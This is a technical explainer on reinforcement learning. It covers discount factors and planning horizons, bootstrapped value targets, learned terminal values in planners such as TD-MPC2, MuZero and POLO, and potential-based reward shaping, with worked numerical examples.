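Even an exact V\* can give little weight to distant rewards, because γ reduces a reward's weight with each step of delay. The usual rule of thumb puts the horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps (used, for example, in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand, 2025). This gives 100 steps for γ = 0.99, while DreamerV3 uses a horizon of 333 steps, or γ ≈ 0.997. A reward at the horizon keeps about 37% of its weight, and later rewards keep less.

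A reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.99^500, about 0.66%, when γ = 0.99, and 0.997^500, about 22%, when γ = 0.997. If an agent must choose between 1 point now and 100 points in 500 steps, it takes the single point when γ = 0.99, because the 100 points are worth only 0.66 to it. When γ = 0.997 they are worth 22, so it waits. More training or a longer planning window won't change the first agent's choice, because the planner discounts simulated rewards by the same γ.

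However, raising γ can change which policy is best, not just make the agent wiser. In the corridor, leaving is the best policy only for γ between about 0.61 and 0.96. Below that range, the prize of 30 is too far away. Above it, earning 1 per step forever is worth more than 30 once. Lefebvre and Durand cite a theorem that any task with finitely many states and actions has a threshold for γ, the Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy stops changing. In the corridor, this threshold is about 0.96.

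With unlimited data, an agent could safely set γ above this threshold. Lefebvre and Durand split the loss from limited data into bias and variance. Bias arises because a γ below the threshold can produce the wrong policy even in a perfect model. Variance is the error added by an imperfect model, and it shrinks with more data. The paper's bounds and its experiments on randomly generated tasks support a shorter horizon in some cases, particularly when the agent can't fully observe the state. An agent that can't tell a good state from a bad one assigns both a value in between, so it has less to gain from looking far ahead.

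Training on truncated returns can also shorten how far ahead a value function predicts. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct a task in which a greedy action earns 1 at every step but triggers a large penalty after the training segment ends. With segments of 10 steps and a penalty of 100, the greedy policy collects 11 points and then loses 100, while a patient policy earns 0. A learner that counts only the rewards inside a segment prefers the greedy policy however much data it has. A reward-only planner makes the same mistake during planning. A k-step target avoids it if V̂(s_k) reflects the penalty and the state includes whether the agent has been greedy.

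### Goal-reaching tasks have a known return

In one kind of task, the target needs neither a sum of recorded rewards nor a bootstrapped estimate. Suppose that the agent receives 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before, and that the episode then ends. The return from a state d steps before the goal is γ^d. If the agent instead receives −1 per step until it arrives, the return is

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

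The training program only has to count the steps from a state to a goal. With hindsight relabelling, any later state in a recording can serve as the goal, so a trajectory of 1,000 states yields 499,500 pairs of a state and a later goal. The value function is fitted to the step counts by plain regression instead of bootstrapping.

*VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) uses these returns as the only training signal for both the value function and the learned model. Its planner searches among actions that a policy network proposes. On OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks with recorded data, VPFlow reached goals in 63.2% of attempts across 17 datasets, compared with 32.9% for the best method without a model. With camera images as input, the rates were 37.6% and 27.5%. The regression doesn't account for all of this performance, since VPFlow averaged 52.1% over all 30 datasets with the search but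 only 28.0% without it.

The count d includes every step the recorded agent took, even detours, so the regression still estimates values under the policy that produced the data. Randomness causes a worse problem. Suppose an action leads to the goal in two steps half the time and into a pit the other half. Recordings that end in the pit never contain the goal, so they contribute no training pair for it, and regression gives the action a value of γ² when the true value is half that. Park, Oberai and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biased when the environment or the data's policy is random, but call it simple, stable and often surprisingly good.

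Discounting also makes states far from the goal hard for a planner to tell apart by value. At γ = 0.99, a state 500 steps away has a value of about 0.0066, and a state three steps closer has about 0.0068. An estimation error of 0.001 would easily hide the difference. With γ = 0.997, the difference is ten times as large.

### Bootstrapping over long tasks

In the chain from A to D, each estimate depended on the next one. If every link adds an error of ε in the same direction, the total error is ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), or ε/(1 − γ). That is 100ε for γ = 0.99 and 333ε for DreamerV3's setting, so errors can accumulate more when γ is closer to 1. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding factor for targets that jump h steps at a time as 1/(1 − γ^h), which is about 20 for h = 5 and γ = 0.99.

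Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured this effect on an artificial combination lock. Each state has one correct action, which moves the agent forward, and any other action sends it back to the start. They trained a standard algorithm, DQN, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, with either one-step or 64-step targets. The one-step version got worse faster as the lock grew. Its TD errors were similar, but its values were much further from the true ones, and these value errors grew with distance from the end. A small TD error means only that neighbouring estimates agree, so a designer who watches the training loss can miss the problem. Larger networks and smaller learning rates helped little.

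The same study then trained standard algorithms on up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount, for four hard robot tasks. None of the algorithms solved all four tasks, and on several the success rate levelled off far below 100%. Changing only the value targets from one step to several improved results substantially on many of the tasks. Other tasks improved only when a high-level policy also set intermediate goals.

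*Transitive RL* compares targets more cleanly, because Park, Oberai and colleagues kept nearly everything else the same. The table gives average success rates in percent on three of those long tasks.

| Task | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Divide and conquer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 3 | 79 | 79 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 19 | 47 | 97 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 13 | 37 | 51 |

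The paper's own divide-and-conquer method estimates the value of a long trip by multiplying the values of two shorter ones, from the state to an intermediate point and from there to the goal. For a goal 1,000 steps away, this can take about 10 rounds of combining estimates instead of 1,000. TD targets with a well-chosen number of steps performed equally well, but the best number varied by task.

These tasks suit long targets because data are plentiful and the robots' movements are close to deterministic. With few recordings and noisy outcomes, shorter targets can work better. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a network that predicts, partway through a robot's attempt, how likely the attempt is to succeed. Monte Carlo targets are noisy at that stage because each attempt either succeeds or fails. TD targets produced predictions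 that followed the progress of the task more consistently.

Researchers often credit TD learning with another advantage, that it can stitch parts of different recordings into a route that no recording contains. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) tested this in a grid world where an agent carries boxes to targets. Monte Carlo methods could stitch too. TD methods were slightly better at it, but network size made a much larger difference than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo.

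Randomness remains a reason to keep a one-step target in the method. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a teleporter that sends the agent with equal probability to a spot one step from the goal or to the far end of a ten-step corridor. Counting the teleport itself, the trip takes 2 or 11 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the true value is 0.938. The divide-and-conquer rule gives 0.980, the value of the 2-step trip, because it treats each recorded step as one that the agent can choose to repeat. More data does not correct this error. *GTRL* adds a one-step TD target, which averages over the possible next states, and keeps the divide-and-conquer rule for long distances. Across 19 OGBench tasks, some random and some deterministic, this combination had the highest average success rate of the methods the paper compared.

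## Adding a learned value at the end of the planning window

With exact values, the corridor agent chose correctly after simulating one step. Learned values are less reliable, so most planners still simulate several steps before adding a value estimate to the score.

### One planning step of TD-MPC2

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes an agent that uses the same settings for 104 simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a robot dog run. One of its five networks, the encoder, turns an observation into a latent state z, a list of 512 numbers, which the other four take as input.

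| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Observation | Latent state z |
| Dynamics | z and an action | Next latent state |
| Reward | z and an action | Reward for that step |
| Value | z and an action | Q̂, the expected return |
| Policy | z | An action with a high Q̂ |

To choose one action, the agent goes through these steps:

1. The encoder turns the current observation into z.
2. The planner sets up a Gaussian distribution for each of the next three actions (H = 3). It starts from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step.
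3. The planner assembles 512 candidate sequences. The policy network supplies 24 of them, and the rest are random draws from the Gaussians.
4. The dynamics network simulates each candidate for three steps, and the planner adds up the predicted rewards with their discounts.
5. At the last simulated state, the policy network proposes one more action. The planner adds γ³ times the value network's estimate for that state and action.
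6. The planner keeps the 64 candidates with the highest totals, the "elites", and refits the Gaussians to them.
7. The planner repeats steps 3 to 6 until it has completed six rounds, or eight for robots with 20 or more controls.
8. The agent draws its next action from the final Gaussian for the first step, carries it out, and starts again from the new observation.

Six rounds of 512 three-step candidates take 9,216 calls to the dynamics network per decision. A reward-only planner that looked 100 steps ahead, the usual horizon for γ = 0.99, would need 307,200 calls for the same number of candidates. Its search would also be harder, because the robot dog has 38 controls and each candidate would consist of 3,800 numbers instead of 114.

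The planner comes almost unchanged from an earlier agent, TD-MPC, which Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, introduced. Its refitting rule weights each elite by its total score φ:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i \Omega_i a_i}{\sum_i \Omega_i}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \Omega_i (a_i - \mu)^2}{\sum_i \Omega_i}}, \qquad \Omega_i = e^{\tau \varphi_i}$$

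Here a_i is elite i's action at a given step, and τ is a constant, 0.5 in both agents. The planner applies the rule separately to each step and each control. Sequences from the policy network are ranked with the rest and affect the plan only if they score in the top 64.

Like LOOP, TD-MPC2 uses one-step TD targets to learn the value of its policy network, because running the planner for every target would take far too much computation. On complex tasks, the TD-MPC planner outperforms its policy network, so a terminal value that is accurate for the policy network can still underestimate the agent's return.

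Early in training, the model's predictions are poor. TD-MPC therefore starts with a window of one step and lengthens it to five over the first 25,000 decisions.

### Scoring two sequences by hand

Suppose a walking robot compares two candidate plans with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. In the first, it lunges forward and earns a reward of 1 at each time step but ends off balance. In the second, it walks carefully, earns less, and ends upright.

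| Candidate | Predicted rewards | Discounted sum | Terminal Q̂ | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunge | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 2.97 | 40 | 41.78 |
| Careful steps | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 2.18 | 42 | 42.93 |

The lunge scores 2.97 + 0.99³ × 40 ≈ 41.78, and the careful steps score 2.18 + 0.99³ × 42 ≈ 42.93. A reward-only planner would choose the lunge, but this planner chooses the careful steps.

Suppose, for simplicity, that these two candidates are the only elites. The lunge's weight relative to the careful steps is e^(−0.5 × 1.15) ≈ 0.56, so it gets 36% of the total weight. If the lunge's first action sets a knee motor to 0.8 and the careful plan sets it to 0.2, the new mean is 0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.2 ≈ 0.42, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. The next round draws most of its candidates from around that setting.

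The terminal value makes up more than 90% of each total, but the choice depends only on the differences between totals, which are small. The careful steps score higher as long as their terminal Q̂ is at least 0.82 above the lunge's. The gap in the table is 2, so an error of 1.2 in one estimate, or about 3%, would be enough to reverse the ranking.

The discount factor also affects how much the terminal value can contribute. TD-MPC2 sets γ from the number of decisions in an episode, which gives 0.99 for 500 decisions and 0.95 for 100. With γ = 0.95, the weight on the terminal value is 0.86 instead of 0.97, and the value covers only about the next 20 steps.

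### Rewards on the branches, a value at the leaf

In chess or Go, the agent chooses among separate moves, so the planner can build a tree of possible futures instead of refitting a Gaussian. DeepMind's AlphaZero builds this tree using the exact rules of the game. Its successor, MuZero, uses a learned model instead, and *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its search in detail.

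Each node of MuZero's tree is a latent state, and each edge is an action. An edge stores its predicted reward, a visit count N, an average return Q, and a probability P that the policy network assigns to the action. The search consists of many simulations, each with three stages.

In the selection stage, the simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each node it follows the edge with the highest value of

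$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

where MuZero first rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, and c stays between 1.25 and 1.29 in a search of 800 simulations. The second term favours actions that the policy network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried.

The expansion stage begins when the simulation reaches an edge that it has never followed. The model predicts the reward and the next latent state, which becomes a new leaf of the tree. The network then estimates the leaf's value v.

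The backup stage then passes the result up the path. For a path of l steps with rewards r₁ to r_l and leaf value v, the return from depth k is

$$G^k = r_{k+1} + \gamma r_{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{l-1-k} r_l + \gamma^{l-k} v.$$

Each edge on the path adds the return from its starting node to its running average:

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N Q + G^{k-1}}{N + 1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N + 1 \qquad \text{for the edge from depth } k-1 \text{ to depth } k.$$

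Schrittwieser and colleagues print the update with G^k, which would leave out the reward on the edge itself. G^{k−1} includes it.

For a three-step path with γ = 0.9, rewards of 0, 2 and 0, and a leaf value of 10, the backup starts at the leaf and moves up to the root.

| Edge | Reward | Return passed to the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Second | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1 |
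| First | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10.1 = 9.09 |

If the first edge already had four visits and an average of 8, its new average is (4 × 8 + 9.09)/5 ≈ 8.22. The return of 9.09 equals the value-based score for this path with H = 3. Without the leaf value, the return would be 1.8.

Tree search has no fixed window length. It goes deeper where Q and P are high, and each edge's value is an average over many leaves, so one leaf whose value is far too high shifts the average only a little at first. The search then runs more simulations through that leaf, and these replace the single estimate with estimates from deeper states. In TD-MPC2, by contrast, the simulation always stops after three steps, so the planner never checks a terminal value by looking further.

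AlphaZero's games have no rewards before the end and no discounting, so the return for every edge on a path is the leaf's value. The value network serves the same purpose as Shannon's evaluation function, but AlphaZero learns it through self-play. A reward-only search would be nearly useless in Go because almost every leaf comes long before the end of the game and would score 0.

MuZero trains its value network to predict the sum of several observed rewards and the search's value estimate for the state that follows them. In board games, the target is the final result. MuZero's value network therefore predicts the return of an agent that searches, while TD-MPC2's predicts the return of its policy network.

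With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. With 50 simulations per search, its median score across 57 Atari games was a record 2,041% of the human level. The best earlier agent in that comparison, R2D2, used no model and had a median of 1,921%.

### Training a policy inside imagined rollouts

An agent can also plan during training and then act without search. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced Dreamer, which trains its policy network to increase the returns of imagined rollouts that end in a learned value.

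TD-MPC2 does more of its computation when choosing an action than Dreamer does. It simulates thousands of steps, whereas Dreamer needs one pass through its policy network.

Hafner and colleagues tested what the value contributes by comparing three agents at different rollout lengths:

- Dreamer, with its value network.
- A version that trained the policy on the imagined rewards alone.
- PlaNet, an earlier agent that searches for actions with a learned model and has no value function.

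The value network made Dreamer less sensitive to rollout length, and Dreamer performed well even with short rollouts. Comparing Dreamer with a version that has no value network isolates this effect better than comparing it with PlaNet, which also differs from Dreamer by searching at decision time.

Dreamer's advantage over PlaNet is less clear with little experience. Hansen and colleagues' TD-MPC paper lists scores for six tasks with camera images after 100,000 steps, and each method scored higher on three. PlaNet scored 710 to Dreamer's 246 at catching a ball in a cup, but 82 to Dreamer's 314 at moving an arm to a target. The scores come from different papers and vary widely between runs, but they fit the fact that a value network has learned nothing about the task when training begins.

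### The same planner with and without a value

POLO, the planner that kept the simulated Hopper upright, provides one of the cleanest comparisons because its model is exact, which rules out model error as the cause of any difference in performance between versions of the planner. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2018) compared POLO with an otherwise similar planner that had no value function, using windows of equal length.

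In one task, a simulated humanoid lying on its back has to stand up, and the reward rises with the height of its body. A planner with a short window and no value makes the humanoid sit up quickly but not stand, because sitting up raises the reward immediately and standing takes a longer chain of movements. POLO learned to make the humanoid stand after 12,000 steps, or 96 seconds of simulated time. In the other task, a five-fingered hand turns a cube towards a target orientation that changes every 75 steps. POLO had the higher average reward at every window length in both tasks, although the humanoid results average only three trials.

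The hand task shows that a value function can contain information the planner lacks. POLO's planner treats the current target as permanent. The value function learns from experience with many targets, so it can give higher values to grips from which the hand could reach whichever target comes next.

Lowrey and colleagues also tested planning without rewards. The planner simulated 64 steps, about half a second, and scored each plan only by the value of its last state. The humanoid still got up from the floor. But when the agent looked only one step ahead with the same value function, it did badly. The value function was good enough to rank states half a second ahead but too rough to choose individual torques.

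POLO's terminal value also helps the agent explore. It combines several value networks so that the result is higher where they disagree, which happens mostly in states the agent hasn't visited. In a maze without rewards, a planner with no value function scores every plan the same. POLO with a 32-step window explored more of the maze than a version that looked one step ahead, because moving down a corridor takes many coordinated steps.

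LOOP plans with a learned model instead of an exact simulator. Sikchi and colleagues compared it with "PETS-restricted", a planner with the same planning window but no terminal value. They tested both on three running robots (HalfCheetah, Walker and the four-legged Ant), a hand that turns a pen, and a claw. PETS-restricted performed poorly, which they attribute to its limited window.

The gap between LOOP and PETS-restricted can't be attributed to the terminal value alone. PETS-restricted searches freely with the cross-entropy method, while LOOP keeps its plans close to those of its policy network. LOOP learned poorly without that restriction. A value function helps a planner only if the planner stays among states and actions whose value estimates are reasonable.

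An experiment with a simulated radio-controlled car gave a clearer result. The car earned reward for driving at a set speed around a circle with a radius of 1 metre. Sikchi and colleagues tested LOOP and PETS, each with and without a safety constraint. Both versions of LOOP learned to drift around the circle, and neither version of PETS did. Their explanation is that drifting requires reasoning beyond the planning window. This is plausible, since the constraint did not affect which methods learned to drift.

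They also ran the opposite test, keeping the value function and removing the planning. CRR and PLAS learned policies and values from fixed datasets of robot movement. Adding LOOP's planner to the trained networks raised scores by an average of 16% for CRR and 29% for PLAS. The gains varied widely. With PLAS on medium-quality data, Hopper's score rose from 32 to 56, while HalfCheetah's rose from 39.3 to 39.5.

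In the TD-MPC paper, Hansen and colleagues tested a reward-only planner with an exact simulator and a ten-step window, twice as long as TD-MPC's. The planner searched less thoroughly than TD-MPC, using 200 candidates and four rounds instead of 512 and six. It did well on movement tasks but tended to fail where rewards were rare, as the corridor example predicts.

Much of the evidence on TD-MPC2 provides little information about the terminal value itself. Its ablations, which remove or change one part of the system at a time, test features such as network normalisation and the number of value networks, and all of them keep the terminal value. The main methods it is compared with, SAC and DreamerV3, also learn value functions. TD-MPC2 far outperformed them on tasks such as picking up 74 different household objects, where it succeeded more than 60% of the time and they failed to learn, but this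 is evidence for the whole design rather than for the terminal value alone.

A terminal value doesn't always add much. Lowrey and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Mingyuan Zhong and colleagues that found it contributed only weakly on relatively simple tasks.

### How much a longer window adds

POLO performed better with longer planning windows. When Lowrey and colleagues changed the size of the humanoid's head, the value function no longer matched the body, and a longer window partly compensated for the mismatch. A year later, Hong, Pajarinen and Peters (2019) got a different result with a learned model in *Model-based Lookahead Reinforcement Learning*.

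Their agent trains a policy network, a value network and a model on the same data. At decision time, the policy network proposes the actions in each simulated sequence. The planner scores the sequences by their rewards plus a terminal value, then averages the actions of the few that score highest. Hong and colleagues tested windows of 2, 5 and 20 steps, each with and without the terminal value, on simulated robots.

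The terminal value improved performance at all three window lengths. With it, the five-step window did about as well as the 20-step window. Hong and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model build up over the longer window and cancel its advantage. POLO didn't have this problem because its simulator was exact. Alternatively, the value estimate may already have been good enough after five steps, leaving the longer window little to correct. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

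Another result supports the explanation based on model errors. Hong and colleagues also tested a planner that searched with the cross-entropy method and used no terminal value. On HalfCheetah and Ant, it did worse than a planner that tried random actions, although its plans had the highest predicted returns of all the methods. The more thorough search had found sequences that were good only in the model.

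Hansen and colleagues took trained TD-MPC agents and varied the length of the planning window at decision time. On a four-legged walking task, more planning generally gave better results. On a running task with the same robot, cutting the window from five steps to one reduced the time per decision from about 20 to 12 milliseconds without a significant loss in performance. On simpler tasks, such as swinging up a pole, the amount of planning mattered little. Using the policy network alone was nearly six times as fast as planning but generally performed worse.

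With a one-step window, the planner uses one predicted reward and then relies on the value network. This works for a running robot, which suggests that TD-MPC's values were quite accurate by the end of training. POLO learned its values from much less experience and with very small networks (two layers of 16 units each), which may be why it depended more on its long window. However, the TD-MPC test changed the window only after training, so it doesn't show that an agent could learn equally well with a one-step window from the start.

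How much MuZero gains from more search also depends on the task. In Go, when Schrittwieser and colleagues increased the thinking time per move from the 0.1 seconds used in training to 10 seconds, MuZero improved as much as AlphaZero, which plans with the exact rules. In Atari games, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off, perhaps because the learned model is less accurate there. MuZero played these games well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network.

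Search during training made a larger difference. In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. The resulting agent, which relied on its learned value alone, learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. A good part of the benefit of search in this game therefore came from the better training targets it produced.

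### Successors and current uses

The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. The book lists robustness, reliability in real deployments, and transfer between tasks as open problems.

Newer systems mostly keep this structure and change how they obtain the value. PL-MPC, the 2026 system in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, modifies the terminal value that scores its plans, along with two other parts of TD-MPC's training. In tests on simulated humanoids, undoing only the change to the terminal value lowered the full system's average score to 296 ± 21. Undoing the change to the value network's training target instead raised the average to 530 ± 275, but the spread is so wide that this is weak evidence of an improvement.

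The terminal value can come from a route planner instead of a neural network. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* describes a design in which a separate route planner builds a set of points across the terrain and stores the remaining cost at each one. The short-window controller then looks up the remaining cost at the end of each candidate path. This design requires a map, or at least a route planner that covers the whole area, which a vehicle in unfamiliar terrain may not have. The paper's own off-road controller uses a learned value instead.

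Learned terminal values are now used outside robotics research, including in the heating controller ADAPT and in 2026 work on autonomous trucks, where a learned terminal cost lets the controller use a short planning window. R2-Dreamer continues Dreamer's approach.

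## Putting long-term information into the reward

A terminal value adds information about the distant future only at the last simulated state. A designer can also spread that information over the steps of a plan by changing the reward, so a planner that only adds up rewards behaves as if it looked further ahead. Researchers call this reward shaping and mostly use it to help agents learn when rewards are rare. One form of it also has an exact connection to terminal values.

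### Rewarding progress without creating loops

Rewarding the agent for each step toward the goal, the obvious way to shape a reward, can change the best policy. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a reward of 10 for every step into a room nearer the exit, with no penalty for walking back. From s5, the agent can leave and collect the prize of 30, or it can keep walking back to s4 and returning, earning 10 on every second step. With γ = 0.9, this loop has a discounted return of 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 47.4, so the best policy under the new reward is to walk back and forth forever.

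Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, explained where such failures come from and how to avoid them. Their method, potential-based shaping, starts from a function Φ, the potential, that gives every state a number. The designer then adds the discounted change in Φ to the reward for each step:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If Φ is 10 times the room number, walking from s4 to s5 earns 0.9 × 50 − 40 = 5, but walking back from s5 to s4 loses 14, so every trip around the loop now loses reward.

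Klassen (2016) discusses a well-known failure of the unprotected kind in slides on the paper. A program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received a reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

Potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best in the long run, whatever function the designer chooses for Φ. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may still be able to make such a change safely.

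Shaping is useful here because it changes how a short-sighted planner behaves. The table shows the shaped rewards for the agent's first step in the corridor under four potentials.

| Potential Φ | Staying in s0 | Walking to s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 1 | 0 |
| 4 times the room number | 1 | 3.6 |
| −4 times the room number | 1 | −3.6 |
| V\* | −0.77 | 0 |

With the second potential, a reward-only planner that looks one step ahead reaches the exit, even though this Φ gives s0 a value of 0 instead of 17.71. With the third, the same planner stays in s0 forever. Leaving is still the best long-run policy under that reward, but a one-step planner can't find it.

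The last row follows a general rule. When Φ = V\*, the expected shaped reward for an action is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). By the Bellman equation, this is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one, so the action with the highest expected immediate reward is also the best in the long run.

The potential must be 0 once an episode has ended, even if the ending was good. In the version of the corridor with a prize of 12, leaving is worth 7.09 and staying forever is worth 10. If the designer gives the exit a potential of 10, a plan that reaches it in six steps gains another 0.9⁶ × 10 ≈ 5.31. Leaving then looks better than staying, so the guarantee no longer holds.

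### Why shaping and a terminal value rank plans alike

The added terms largely cancel when a planner adds them up. Over three steps, their discounted sum is

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big].$$

Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. The same cancellation over H steps gives

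$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r'_t \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^H \Phi(s_H) \;-\; \Phi(s_0).$$

The first two terms on the right sum to the value-based score, with Φ as the terminal value. The last term is the same for every candidate plan, because all plans start in the current state. A reward-only planner that uses the shaped reward therefore ranks plans in the same order as a planner with terminal value Φ.

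In the corridor with Φ = V\* and a three-step window, staying scores 2.71 + 0.729 × 17.71 − 17.71 ≈ −2.09, and walking scores 0.729 × 24.30 − 17.71 ≈ 0. A terminal value would produce the same difference of 2.09.

The identity also shows why shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal over an infinite horizon. As H grows, γ^H Φ(s_H) goes to zero if Φ is bounded, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

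The cancellation doesn't depend on an accurate model or an accurate Φ, since it involves only the states the planner simulates. It does require the planner to discount with the same γ as the shaping. If the planner sums the shaped rewards without discounting, a term of −(1 − γ)Φ(s) is left over for every intermediate state, and plans are penalized for passing through states with high Φ.

Wiewiora (2011) proves a related equivalence for agents that learn Q-values without planning. One agent receives shaped rewards and starts with all its estimates at 0. The other receives ordinary rewards and starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in state s. Given the same experience, both make the same updates, because the second agent's TD error is

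$$r + \gamma\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big],$$

where Q is the first agent's estimate. This is also the first agent's TD error with the shaped reward.

For a learner, a potential Φ is an initial guess at the value function, and experience gradually corrects a poor guess. A planner with a fixed Φ and a short window can't make this correction, so it repeats the same mistake at every decision. It needs a Φ that improves with experience, which amounts to learning a terminal value.

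### Rewards that no terminal value can match

Potential-based rewards are a small part of the rewards a designer could choose. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, asked whether the others offer any advantage to a planner with limited computing time. They separate the designer's reward, which measures success, from the agent's reward, which the planner adds up. The best agent reward is the one that makes this planner collect the most of the designer's reward, even if the two are quite different.

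Sorg and colleagues prove the identity above, so a potential-based reward can reproduce any evaluation of the states at the leaves of a search tree. They also show that a general reward can express preferences that no leaf evaluation can. For example, two plans might start in the same state and reach the same final state after two steps, one through state X and the other through state Y, with no reward on the way. Any leaf evaluation gives both plans the same score, but adding a reward of −1 for entering Y separates them.

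The equivalence between shaping and leaf evaluation depends on the planner making the same choices when every score shifts by the same constant. Sorg and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed for every approximate planner, but it holds for the ones they use. It also holds for TD-MPC2's refitting rule, where a constant shift multiplies all the elites' weights by the same factor, and dividing by the sum of the weights cancels that factor.

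The extra freedom doesn't help a planner whose only defect is its short window. If the planner computes every average exactly, V\* at the leaves already leads to the best action, and no reward can improve on that. Sorg and colleagues therefore looked at planners with other defects.

The test environment was a maze of 25 squares, 8 of them pits. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start. On each move, the agent slipped to one side or the other with probability 0.2. The agent learned its model by counting the outcomes it observed.

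Sparse Sampling, the first imperfect planner, estimates each average from a few sampled outcomes (two in this experiment). Suppose a square has a pit on one side, so a move past it ends in the pit 10% of the time. Two samples both miss the pit with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and the move then looks safe. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates at each level of the tree also causes overestimation.

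Sorg and colleagues used gradient ascent on the designer's reward to learn a table of rewards and, separately, a table of leaf values. Averaged over 100 random mazes, the learned rewards beat the learned leaf values at every planning depth. They also beat leaf values learned by SARSA, a form of TD learning. With V\* at the leaves, a planner did better looking one step ahead than three, because a deeper tree contains more sampling errors.

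A suitable reward can remove these errors. Shaping with V\* gives a reward whose average is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) but which varies with the sampled outcome. If the designer instead sets the reward to Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) for every outcome, the best action gets exactly 0 and every other action gets less. Sparse Sampling then ranks the first moves correctly at any depth with a single sample. However, writing down this reward requires the solution to the whole problem.

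The second planner, UCT, averages returns over many simulations, much as MuZero's search does, so bad moves from early simulations stay in the average even after it starts avoiding them. To isolate this effect, Sorg and colleagues tested it in a maze without slipping, with 100 simulations per decision. The learned rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour at every depth from 1 to 15. The learned leaf values did worse at depth 15 than at depth 5. At depth 5, they still beat exact V\* at the leaves, so the best leaf value for an imperfect planner need not be the true one.

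These results come from very small mazes. The reward table has an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, while the leaf table has one per state, so part of the gain may come from having more numbers to adjust. The argument matters most where outcomes are random and the planner samples few of them. In a robot simulator with nearly deterministic movements, a designer has less reason to look beyond potential-based rewards.

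### Adding up values along a path

Some planners add a value estimate at every simulated state, not just the last. This resembles potential-based shaping but lacks the subtraction that makes the terms cancel. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes both direct shaping, which adds the potential Φ to the reward at each step, and potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in Φ.

Suppose the plan follows the policy that V describes and nothing is random. Then V(s_t) is the discounted sum of all the rewards from step t onwards, and adding up the values along the path gives

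$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^t\, V(s_t) \;=\; \sum_{j \ge 1} \min(j, H)\; \gamma^j r_j.$$

A reward at step 1 counts once, a reward at step 2 counts twice, and every reward from step H onwards counts H times. The reward for the current step, r₀, isn't counted.

The error can stop an agent from collecting its prize. Suppose the corridor agent is in s5, where V\* is 30, and can stand still without reward. Its planner looks three steps ahead and adds up the discounted rewards and state values along the way. Leaving at once scores 30, since the episode ends and no value remains. Standing still twice and then leaving scores 27 + 24.3 + 24.3 = 75.6, the highest available score, so the planner stands still at every decision and never leaves. With potential-based shaping, leaving scores 0 and standing still for three steps scores −8.13.

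In a task whose only aim is to reach a goal quickly, the goal has the highest value, so a plan gains nothing by hovering just short of it. If outcomes are deterministic and the values are exact, a shortest path also has the highest possible value at every step. Scoring plans by their last, average or highest value would then lead to the same choice. Any difference between these rules in practice must come from errors in the values or the model, or from a search that misses the shortest path.

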